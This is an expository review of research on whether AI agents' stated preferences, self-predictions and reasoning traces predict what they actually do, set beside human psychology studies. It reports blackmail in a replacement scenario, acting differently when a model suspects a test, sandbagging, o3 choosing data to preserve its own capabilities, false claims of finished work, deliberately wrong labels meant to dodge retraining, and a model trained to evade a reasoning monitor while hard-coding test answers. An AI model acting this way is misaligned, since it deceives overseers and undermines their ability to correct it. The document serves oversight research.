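Hypothetical answers about money are often useful for predicting what people will actually pay. James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies in a 2005 meta-analysis of stated preference valuation, in which people say how much they would pay for something. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, though in some studies it was many times higher. The gap tended to be smaller when people chose between options instead of naming a sum. Where the ratio is stable, a forecaster can divide the stated amount by it. With a ratio of 1.35, a stated £13.50 suggests a payment of about £10.

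An intention differs from a hypothetical choice because it concerns something the person expects to face, such as exercising next week. People still often fail to act on their intentions. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behavior changed by only 0.36.

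In the same year, Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of specific plans in the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", and found that such plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. Someone who plans to run on Tuesday straight after work has settled when and how to act, and doesn't have to decide again when tired that evening. Such a plan combines the two exercises, since it includes both the choice and a rehearsal of how to carry it out.

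### What language models say and choose

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated views with their choices in 1,225 pairs of questions. In one pair, the model first says whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, then plays a summer camp counsellor choosing between an individual obstacle race and a team challenge. GPT-4-Turbo's answers matched in 76% of pairs, the best result among 12 models. The answers of Llama-2-7B, a small model, matched in 50%, the rate expected from random answers.

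The "deeds" in this test are also multiple-choice answers, so it compares an abstract question with a detailed hypothetical one. Some mismatches may have causes other than hypocrisy. One set of questions tests economic theory, where a model can define GDP correctly and still get a calculation wrong. Xu and colleagues found that models without chat training often gave both options nearly equal probability, so two of their answers could disagree by chance. They conclude that further training made the inconsistency worse, but the share of matching answers rose in three of the five models they tested before and after that training.

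The match between stated preferences and choices also depends on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They found that stated preferences correlated much better with forced choices when models could decline to state a preference, which removed weak preferences from the comparison. When models could also decline to choose, they did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A forced choice can therefore make a model seem to have a preference when it has hardly any.

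A model's stated preferences can be consistent and still have little effect on its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

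The models could have done better work, since work prompted by a plain appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. They also responded to the sponsor, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. But their own rankings did not affect how well they wrote.

Results from games are similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when there were no later moves to consider. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about the other player's money varied by game and model.

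### Can a model predict itself?

A model might have information about its own behavior that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested this by training models to predict how they would respond in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained other models to predict the first models' responses from records of those models' behavior. The first models predicted themselves more accurately than the others did, which the researchers took as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

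*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an objection to treating accurate self-prediction as evidence of introspection. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most of all. On this account, a model predicts itself well because of that resemblance, as an identical twin might, without observing its own workings.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, added a comparison to test how much a model's answers about itself are specific to that model. They measured nine kinds of behavior, including giving in to users, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. For giving in, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates for itself and for capable AI systems in general. The table gives the average correlation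 between each set of predictions and the model's measured behavior.

| What the model was shown | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. Predicting from the average measured behavior of other models, without asking any questions, reached 0.53. On tests of how agents follow policies, a large part of the variation was specific to each model, and the models still failed to predict it, so the result can't be explained by all the models behaving alike.

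When models had only a description to go on, they did give lower estimates for themselves than for AI in general on behaviors where a high rate is harmful, by 15 percentage points on average. On the four tests where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the newer models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted their own behavior about as badly as smaller models, although the results are uncertain enough that the newer models could be modestly better.

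These results are compatible with Binder's because the tasks differ. Binder's models predicted a feature of one response to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a feature may already be present in the network as it reads the prompt, while a rate across many situations isn't stored anywhere. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it directly. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, the models got better at predicting the behavior in those records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so they had partly learned to describe how they behaved before it.

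For the developer with the failing test, the agent's "no" is therefore a forecast about AI agents in general, shaded in its own favor.

### From refusing in words to calling a tool

A model's refusals in chat are also a poor guide to what it does with tools, even though refusing a request is more than describing a hypothetical choice. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same rules and 1,500 financial scenarios, either in a text-only chat or with tools that could carry out transactions. Neither model broke the rules in text, but violations reached 85% with tools.

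*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a gap across five models and 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models made an unsafe tool call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the models, the pattern of activations associated with refusal was weaker when they were choosing a tool. Restoring it prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so something else about having tools must also matter. (Some models even refuse in words and make the forbidden call in the same run.)

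As in the shock experiment, there is more harm in actions than in words, but the resemblance may be superficial. A person who keeps the £20 gains something, whereas an unsafe transfer has no obvious benefit for the model. Developers may simply have trained refusal mostly on conversations, so that it carries over poorly to tool calls.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

Models also distinguish real situations from staged ones, and sometimes behave differently in the two. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that the models were about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider in its reasoning whether the scenario was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the scenario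 was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

The large difference means that the statement about testing predicts the choice, but doesn't show that it changed the choice. If all the runs began from the same prompt, something in the traces must have influenced the action, as explained earlier. It could have been that statement or other reasoning that tended to appear with it.

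Experiments that change a model's activations give more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models towards or away from an internal representation of being tested. They used pairs of tasks, such as faking a transcript from Stanford University or from an invented "Test University". The size and direction of the effect on compliance differed between models.

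A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave better. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models they were being evaluated made them distort information less and take fewer risky routes, but also made them slightly more likely to underperform selectively.

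Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which adding or removing sentences about being tested barely changed the answers of open reasoning models, but also work in which such sentences made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. AISI found Kimi K2.5 about equally prone to blackmail whether or not it mentioned a test. Models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever saying that they were being evaluated.

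Models' remarks about being tested are also becoming a worse guide to whether they have noticed a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Being asked can itself prompt the suspicion, so these figures don't establish how often Opus 4.6 had noticed at the time.

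Donnelly and colleagues tried to get around this by training a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then checked whether three kinds of tool could predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. None did so reliably.

### What makes a situation real for a model

A person who imagines having £20 has no money in front of them. A language model receives hypothetical and real choices alike as text or other input, and its probabilities depend only on that input and its training. If a test gives the model exactly the same input as a real task, the model is equally likely to issue a delete command whether the command would erase a customer's records or a copy made for the test. If the probabilities differ between a hypothetical and a real task, the input must differ, unless the model or its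 settings have changed.

People in experiments may also have to infer whether a choice is real. In FeldmanHall's experiment, participants' choices never shocked the other person, because the video had been recorded earlier, and Bostyn's mice were never in danger. Participants acted on evidence that the harm was real. But people who agree to imagine a scene know they are imagining it, however detailed it becomes, while a model has to infer whether a scenario is hypothetical from its input and what it has learned. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task affected models' suspicions of being tested more than the realism of the surrounding scenario did.

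In principle, a developer can forecast an agent's behavior better by running a copy of it in a simulation of the situation than by asking it what it would do, but the simulation has to be very accurate. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios resembling each of their tests and measured how models behaved in them. Behavior in the new scenarios correlated with behavior in the original tests at only 0.14 on average, though the correlation was 0.56 for the agentic misalignment scenarios. The simulation also has to stay accurate as the agent acts. If the copy runs a command and a simulated file system returns something the real one would not, the copy's prompt differs from the real agent's from then on.

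When the agent with the failing test writes its reasoning trace, its prompt already contains the real files, the error message and the user's instructions. In this respect, the trace is closer to the near-real version of the shock experiment than to the short written version, which is more like asking the agent in a chat what it would do.

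## Do AI agents do what their reasoning concludes?

Even when its prompt contains the real task, an agent may reach a conclusion that its reasoning doesn't support, or it may state one decision and carry out another.

Suppose the agent with the failing test writes that the user has forbidden changes to the tests and that the function rounds dates incorrectly. Both points favour fixing the function. If the agent then writes "so I'll update the expected value" and does it, it acts on its conclusion, but that conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning. If it writes "so I'll fix the function" and then changes the test, the conclusion was sound but the agent didn't act on it. A monitor that reads only the stated decision would predict the test edit in the first case but not in the second.

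Write g for the action that the reasoning supports, c for the action the agent says it will take, and a for the action it takes. If a differs from g, then c must differ from g or a must differ from c, so

P(a ≠ g) ≤ P(c ≠ g) + P(a ≠ c)

By similar logic, P(a ≠ g) is at least the difference between the two terms on the right. If 10% of an agent's conclusions don't follow from its reasoning and 1% of its actions contradict its conclusions, then between 9% and 11% of its actions depart from its reasoning. Nearly all of these departures come from the less reliable step, so it helps to measure the two steps separately.

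### A decision on its own line

Wang did this with agents playing Texas Hold'em poker. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands against copies of themselves that had different prompts. One prompt told the model to think step by step and then write its decision on a separate line after a fixed tag. The model could fold (give up the hand), check (pass without betting), call (match the current bet) or raise. It then wrote the chosen action again in the format the simulator executed.

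The tagged decision and the action differed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. Wang also used a program to extract the decision from the rest of the text by searching for phrases such as "should raise" and taking the last match. By that measure, the mismatch rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of those mismatches are extraction errors, because the program often counted passing mentions as decisions. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

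The low rates are real, but the test was easy. The tag comes just before the action, so the model only has to repeat a word. The small model in the grid-world study had also nearly always settled on a move before it wrote a conclusion, so the conclusion should be accurate. DeepSeek's figure is even weaker evidence about reasoning traces, because that model returns its reasoning separately and the tag is part of its answer. The comparison is therefore between two neighbouring parts of the answer.

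An agent that contradicts itself in 0.7% of its decisions has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred decisions, if the contradictions are independent.

### A rule restated and overridden

To test whether conclusions follow from reasoning, Wang used another prompt that required four labelled lines: estimates of the agent's equity and pot odds, a rule, and a decision. Equity is roughly the agent's chance of winning the pot. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call, so if the pot holds 15 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10 / 25 = 0.4. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

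In the hand mentioned earlier, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167. The rule was to raise with any equity above 0.217, and Haiku's was nearly twice that. Haiku wrote out the rule correctly but still called, explaining that the hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents.

Wang compared each decision with the one the rule would give if the agent knew its true equity, which a program estimated from 500 simulations. Haiku departed from this reference in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and 653 of those contained everything needed to find the cause:

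- In 37.8%, Haiku's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, the numbers were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them.
- The other 28.8% were close calls.

Misapplied rules account for 11.3% of all 1,928 decisions. The true share of conclusions that contradicted Haiku's own numbers may be higher, because a decision with a bad estimate counted as an estimation error even if Haiku also misapplied the rule.

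Haiku was more cautious than the rule in 217 of the 218 misapplications (99.5%). Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so something else must be overriding the rule, probably a habit of hedging. Haiku's equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, which supports this argument. But the 99.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects how often the rule called for a raise. Raising is the boldest action available, so every departure from a raise counts as cautious.

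The rule may also not have been Haiku's own conclusion, since the prompt dictated it word for word. Wang describes it as a simplified heuristic rather than an optimal strategy, and Haiku may have overridden it because it judged the rule to be poor advice for that hand. When a stricter prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, even with a weak-looking hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. If Haiku had been unable to apply the rule, the stricter prompt would not have helped so much.

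DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions. Most of its errors came from poor estimates of equity or from close calls. How well an agent's conclusions follow from its reasoning therefore depends on the model, and Haiku's rate can't be used as an estimate for other models.

### The button nobody has pressed

Models depart further from their own calculations in bandit games, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 27B a set of coloured buttons and 50 presses. They told it to follow the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each button a score. In the version they use for their training examples, the score is

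U = m + √(1 / n)

where m is the button's average payoff so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed it. A button with an average of 0.54 after four presses scores 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04. The second term favours buttons that the player knows little about, and a button that nobody has pressed has an infinite score, so the player should try it first.

Gemma worked out the right button 87% of the time, but pressed it in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. These two choices differ only when the top-scoring button is new, so Gemma typically failed by working out that it should try a new button and then pressing a familiar one. When Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the algorithm.

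The study shows a gap between calculation and action, but not where it arises. It compares the scores Gemma computed with the button it pressed, without checking whether Gemma announced a decision in between. Gemma may have written that it would press the familiar button and then done so, as Haiku announced its calls. Gemma is also older and smaller than today's leading models. Reinforcement learning on the game reduced the problem somewhat, with the smallest Gemma 2 model trying 12% more of the buttons afterward.

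### From a sentence to a tap

A poker agent only has to repeat its decision, but an agent that operates a phone has to turn a conclusion such as "open the search bar" into a tap at particular coordinates, which leaves more room for error.

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied six such agents on three collections of phone tasks. Human annotations gave the correct action for each step. Another model read the agent's reasoning and the screenshot, and inferred which action the reasoning implied. In 2% to 22% of steps, depending on the agent and the tasks, the reasoning implied the correct action but the agent did something else. In 2% to 11%, the agent acted correctly although its reasoning implied a different action.

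These figures are uncertain because the model that interpreted the reasoning made mistakes. On samples where two human annotators agreed, it was right 77% to 94% of the time. The 22% comes from the agent GUI-Owl-7B on a set of Chinese apps, where the interpreting model was wrong in 21% of the samples. Its errors alone could account for much of that gap. The interpreting model was also one of the six agents. It had the fewest cases of correct reasoning followed by a wrong action on two of the three collections, perhaps because it made the same mistakes when interpreting its reasoning as when acting on it.

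Some mismatches also come from strict scoring. In one example, an agent trying to leave a page in the New York Times app wrote that it would tap the back button in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's own back key. Dong and colleagues count this as a correct action with wrong reasoning, although the agent did essentially what it said it would.

Some of the gap is probably real. Agents new to the Chinese apps often reasoned well and then acted wrongly, as one would expect if they had trouble finding the right spot on an unfamiliar screen. A person can similarly plan a movement correctly and miss the target. A monitor could forecast what such an agent is trying to do, but not where it will tap. Larger versions of one agent showed smaller gaps, but the size of the improvement is unclear because Dong and colleagues put the largest version's gap above 10%, while their own table gives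 about 9% for versions a tenth of the size.

The robot-control model described earlier is a more extreme case, since its movements apparently didn't depend on the meaning of the text it wrote.

### Judging that a task needs a tool

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use tools when they judge that they need them. In one run, a model only had to name the tools a task required. In a separate run, it tried to complete the task and could call any tools. Some of the 1,076 tasks required outside tools, such as a weather service. Others, such as translation, required none, and the rest were mixed.

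The study's main measure of mismatch is the share of tasks where a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, minus the share where it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The table shows both shares and the gap for some of the 18 models.

| Model | Tasks | Right judgement, wrong action | Wrong judgement, right action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | Tools required | 43.9% | 1.3% | 42.6 |
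| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | Tools required | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | No tools required | 19.9% | 13.6% | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | No tools required | 42.0% | 8.3% | 33.7 |
| GPT-5 | Mixed | 73.6% | 1.1% | 72.6 |

On tasks that required tools, the instruct version of Qwen3-235B often recognised that it needed a tool but then didn't use it correctly. The reasoning version usually used the tool correctly once it recognised the need. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning on, often judged correctly that it needed no tool and called one anyway.

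Judgement and action can disagree often even when the gap is small, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a gap of only 6.3 points on tasks that required no tools, but in a third of those tasks its judgement was right and its action wrong, or the reverse.

A "wrong" action in this test can also be harmless. GPT-5 acted correctly on only 9% of the mixed tasks by this scoring but completed 63% of them, which means that many of its unexpected tool choices still worked. Li and colleagues' test therefore measures efficiency as much as consistency.

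The judgement is closer to a forecast that the model makes when asked in advance than to a conclusion that it then acts on, because the judgement and the action come from separate runs. The same applies to models that refuse a request in chat but make the unsafe call when they have tools, because the two prompts differ. But the models that refused in words and made the forbidden call in the same run did contradict a stated decision.

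### One model in two roles

Some systems divide the work between a planner, which sets sub-goals, and an actor, which chooses each move. The planner's text is then a conclusion that another model run has to carry out. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such pairs on Sokoban and grid-world puzzles. The planner and actor each described the screen in a fixed format, and a program compared their descriptions when both had seen the same screen.

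Even when the same model played both roles, the reports differed in at least one respect at 26.5% of handoffs for Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an actor thought a box was one column further right than it was, pushed right twice instead of right and then up, and made the puzzle unsolvable.

Much of this disagreement comes from reading images. When the researchers described the board in text instead of showing a screenshot, disagreement fell to 9.6% for Opus 5 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Random sampling explains only a small part of the rest. When the researchers sampled each role repeatedly on the same 300 screens, Opus 5's planner and actor disagreed with each other 22.8 percentage points more often than each disagreed with itself. The roles' different prompts apparently lead the same network to read the same picture differently.

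The paper also reports that 85% of failed runs contained a mismatch. On its own, this is weak evidence that mismatches cause failure, because at Opus 5's mismatch rate, about 84% of runs with six handoffs would contain at least one mismatch whether or not they failed, assuming mismatches occur independently.

A controlled test is more convincing. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, as the actor, impossible sub-goals. It handed them back to the planner in 0.4% of cases, but in 94.5% when it also received the relevant facts about the board. Random facts in the same format had no such effect.

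Actors usually pursued the sub-goal they received. Of the runs where the actor followed every sub-goal, 82.9% still contained a mismatch about the state of the board. Someone who read only the planner's text could therefore predict what the actor would try to achieve, but would sometimes be wrong about its moves.

### Contradictions in frontier models

Most of these experiments use games or routine tasks, where the agent has little reason to say one thing and do another. In an appendix to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues collect published cases in which a leading model's output doesn't match its reasoning.

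In several cases, an agent's action clearly contradicted its plan. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 had to select random strings as training data that would remove some of its capabilities. Its reasoning correctly identified the random strings, but its tool call selected readable commands meant to preserve those capabilities. This version had been through training intended to reduce scheming. OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that it couldn't verify any references and should tell the user, then supplied references that it had apparently made up.

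GPT-5.6 Sol rarely promises to keep working after its turn ends, which it cannot do. When it does make such a promise, it has often planned in its reasoning not to. On coding tasks where the necessary tools were missing, it recognised the problem in its reasoning and often considered explaining it, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would proceed as though the changes had worked, which at least gave a monitor some warning.

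In other cases the model's final answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced a competition problem to the fraction 27903/32768 and had to add the numerator and denominator. They add up to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic suspects that the model had memorised it. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24, noticed that it kept writing 48, and answered 48, the incorrect answer that the training rewarded. Anthropic saw this often when a training answer was wrong, but rarely in a pilot of ordinary use.

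One of the cases may not be a mismatch between reasoning and action. Claude Mythos Preview had to label whether another model had followed an instruction. Its reasoning identified the correct label, "non-compliant", but it answered "compliant" because it expected developers to use the honest label to train against behavior it valued. If that motive appeared in the trace, the dishonest answer followed from the reasoning, and a monitor could have predicted it.

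Researchers picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common such contradictions are. In several of them, the reasoning favoured one output while training had plausibly favoured another, such as a memorised answer or a report that the work was done. This suggests that a stated conclusion is less reliable when the two conflict than it is in poker.

### Which statement counts as the conclusion

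Anwar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether a model's output followed the last plan its reasoning had settled on. Options the model had considered earlier didn't count, and the judge could decide that the reasoning never settled on a plan. On three sets of harmful requests, the output agreed with the settled plan in 71% to 84% of cases. The other cases include traces without a clear plan, so not all of them are contradictions.

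Reading a trace before it is finished makes the mismatch look much larger. Anwar and colleagues cut traces off at various points and looked at the latest plan in each. In 51% to 69% of the traces that led to a safe answer, that plan was to comply with the harmful request. Such plans caused 93% of the monitor's false alarms on one of the three sets. The models could still change their plan in the rest of the trace, so their answers didn't necessarily contradict their reasoning.

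Training can also create a real mismatch between reasoning and action. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Its programs then agreed with its reasoning only 6.8% of the time. When asked for a function that calculates tetrahedral numbers, it wrote the correct formula in its trace, but its program only returned 35 and 56, the expected results for the two visible tests, and would fail on any other input.

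Further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the output raised agreement to 78.6%. When the researchers then gave the evasive model traces written by the retrained one, 47.6% of its programs were correct, compared with 12.0% when it used its own traces. The evasive model's code still depended heavily on its reasoning, even though a reader who took that reasoning literally would usually have predicted the wrong program.

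## What the written reasoning leaves out

An agent can do what its reasoning concludes even when the reasoning omits what led to that conclusion. Suppose a deadline makes an agent edit a failing test, but the only reason given in its trace is that the expected value looks wrong. A monitor could predict the edit from the trace and still be wrong about its cause. People also leave out causes when they explain their choices, and psychologists have debated for decades how often this happens.

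### Stockings and swapped photographs

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people picked the best of several identical pairs of stockings. A pair's position affected how often people chose it, but people didn't mention position when they explained their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their behavior and explain it with general theories about why people do things.

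*Stranger than Fiction* points out that such an explanation can be more accurate than it seems. A pair of stockings in a favoured position might look brighter. Someone who says they chose the brightest pair would then be reporting their reason correctly, even though that pair wasn't actually the brightest. Someone else might take the question as a request to justify the choice, and not try to say what caused it.

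A stronger objection is that people can describe their choices well when researchers ask about them precisely. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose 100 times between two rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. On average, their reports correlated at 0.80 with the weights that best explained their choices, and at 0.86 in a second study with fresh choices for each person. For films, the correlation was 0.57. Other people who saw the same choices, and could earn money for accuracy, scored 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants therefore weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had chosen.

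About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still at least 0.75 excluding those people. The result surprised specialists, as 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 on average. Still, it doesn't overturn the stocking experiment. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the questions listed the attributes for them. Nobody asked about influences that weren't on the list, such as the order in which the homes appeared.

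In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues found that people will even explain choices they didn't make, an effect called choice blindness. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, received its photograph and explained their choice. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other face. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to report 87% of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion.

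But people may detect a swap without reporting it, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence of this from pupil size and behavior. If so, the 87% overstates how often people miss the swap, though people still readily explain choices they never made.

These explanations came after the choice, whereas an agent writes its trace before it acts. The trace can still be a story about a choice the network has already made. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* recalls that Nisbett and Wilson also limited their claim, accepting that people know their own plans better than observers do. A person can correctly predict that they will accept a job even if they are wrong about why.

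### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of such omissions in reasoning models. As *Reasoning for No Reason* describes, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. They used six kinds of hint. In one, the user politely suggested an answer. In another, a symbol marked the desired answers in a set of worked examples. In a third, the prompt included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. When a model adopted the hinted answer, a second model checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

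Researchers have since tested more models and other kinds of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews some of this work, including a comparison in which three reasoning models disclosed what influenced them much more than models without reasoning training did. The comparison used only hints that encourage a model to agree with the user, so the result may not hold for other kinds of hints. Another study in the review suggests that a model's reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user.

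The rate at which traces mention a hint is an imperfect measure of how often they reveal its influence. Models sample their text, so an answer can change between two runs by chance, and we shouldn't expect a trace to mention a hint that didn't cause the change. Zaman and Srivastava also warn that a trace can repeat a hint that had no influence on the reasoning. Searching for the hint's words can therefore wrongly count traces that only repeat the hint and miss traces that reflect its influence without naming it.

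### Whether the model needed its trace

A model can follow a hint by copying the suggested letter. According to Bürger and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that the known omissions come from tasks like this, where the model doesn't need its trace to reach the answer. The trace may then rationalise an answer the network has already computed. When a task does require the trace, Emmons and colleagues argue, the relevant reasoning has to appear in it and a monitor can find it. In their experiments on such tasks, monitoring was perfect or close to it.

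This is only partly good news for developers. A complicated attack presumably requires a trace, but a model can need its trace for one part of a task and not for another. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that has to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units before it can make a diagnosis. The model needs the trace for the conversion, but it might then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). The age could therefore affect the diagnosis without appearing in the trace.

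They therefore distinguish four levels of necessity. The table illustrates each level with an agent that cheats on a coding task, adapted from one of their examples.

| Level | What the model needs the trace for | The cheating agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is simple, and so is the cheat: the agent changes the expected value in a test. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The agent has to reason at length to discover that it can't repair the function. Changing the test then takes no further reasoning. |
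| 2 | Processing what the monitor is looking for | The option of cheating sways the agent's reasoning about the function at several points, but no step is devoted to it. |
| 3.m | Processing it in at least m forward passes in a row, mainly devoted to it | The cheat is so complicated that the agent has to plan it step by step. |

Each level includes the requirements of the ones above it in the table. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested tasks at Level 3.m. If so, the near-perfect results Emmons and colleagues got provide little evidence about an agent that needs its trace to understand the code but can cheat without it.

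Even Level 3.m doesn't guarantee that the plan appears in words, since a model could write unrelated text while working out the plan internally. Bürger and colleagues only hypothesise that traces become monitorable when m is large enough, and they make exceptions for models whose reasoning is illegible, models that can control what they write in their reasoning, and models that developers have trained directly on their reasoning.

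### Scoring an omission

To measure omissions, Bürger and colleagues compare how often a model gives a particular answer under different conditions. The first subscript below shows whether the prompt contains the factor of interest (1) or not (0). The second shows whether the model writes a trace:

- p₁₁ is the probability of the answer with the factor and a trace.
- p₀₁ is the probability without the factor but with a trace.
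- p₁₀ is the probability with the factor but no trace.

The share of answers that the factor must have influenced is at least

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

or zero if the difference is negative. Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction, and use it to estimate, for instance, how many cases of lung cancer among smokers would not have occurred without smoking. Let q be the share of the traces leading to that answer that present the factor as an influence. The score is

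M = min(1, q / R)

A score below 1 means the traces disclose the factor less often than it must have affected the answer. Bürger and colleagues count only cases where p₁₀ is below 0.01, to restrict the score to answers that needed a trace.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a coding agent edits the failing test in 25% of runs when the user mentions that the software ships tonight, and in 10% of runs when the user doesn't. Without a trace it almost never makes the edit. Then

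R = (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.25 = 0.6

In 1,000 runs with the deadline, the agent makes 250 edits. About 100 would be expected anyway, so the deadline influenced at least 150, or 0.6 of them. If the deadline appears as a reason in 45 of the 250 traces, q is 45 / 250 = 0.18 and the score is 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3. The deadline then appears as a reason at most 30% as often as it influenced an edit.

The true figure could be lower, because the deadline may also have influenced the other 100 edits. If it influenced all 250, the disclosure rate was only 18%. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. A model could score 1 by listing everything in the prompt as an influence, because the method never establishes that a factor had no influence.

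The score can also be too harsh. It penalizes a trace for omitting any factor with a substantial effect, but some of these factors may matter only when the options are almost equally good. For example, someone torn between two restaurants might pick the one on the sunny side of the street and reasonably not mention the sun when explaining the choice.

### Diagnoses that depend on the patient's sex

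Bürger and colleagues' main example is a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. They removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version of a patient's record. They scored a fact only if including it raised the chance of the correct diagnosis by more than eight percentage points.

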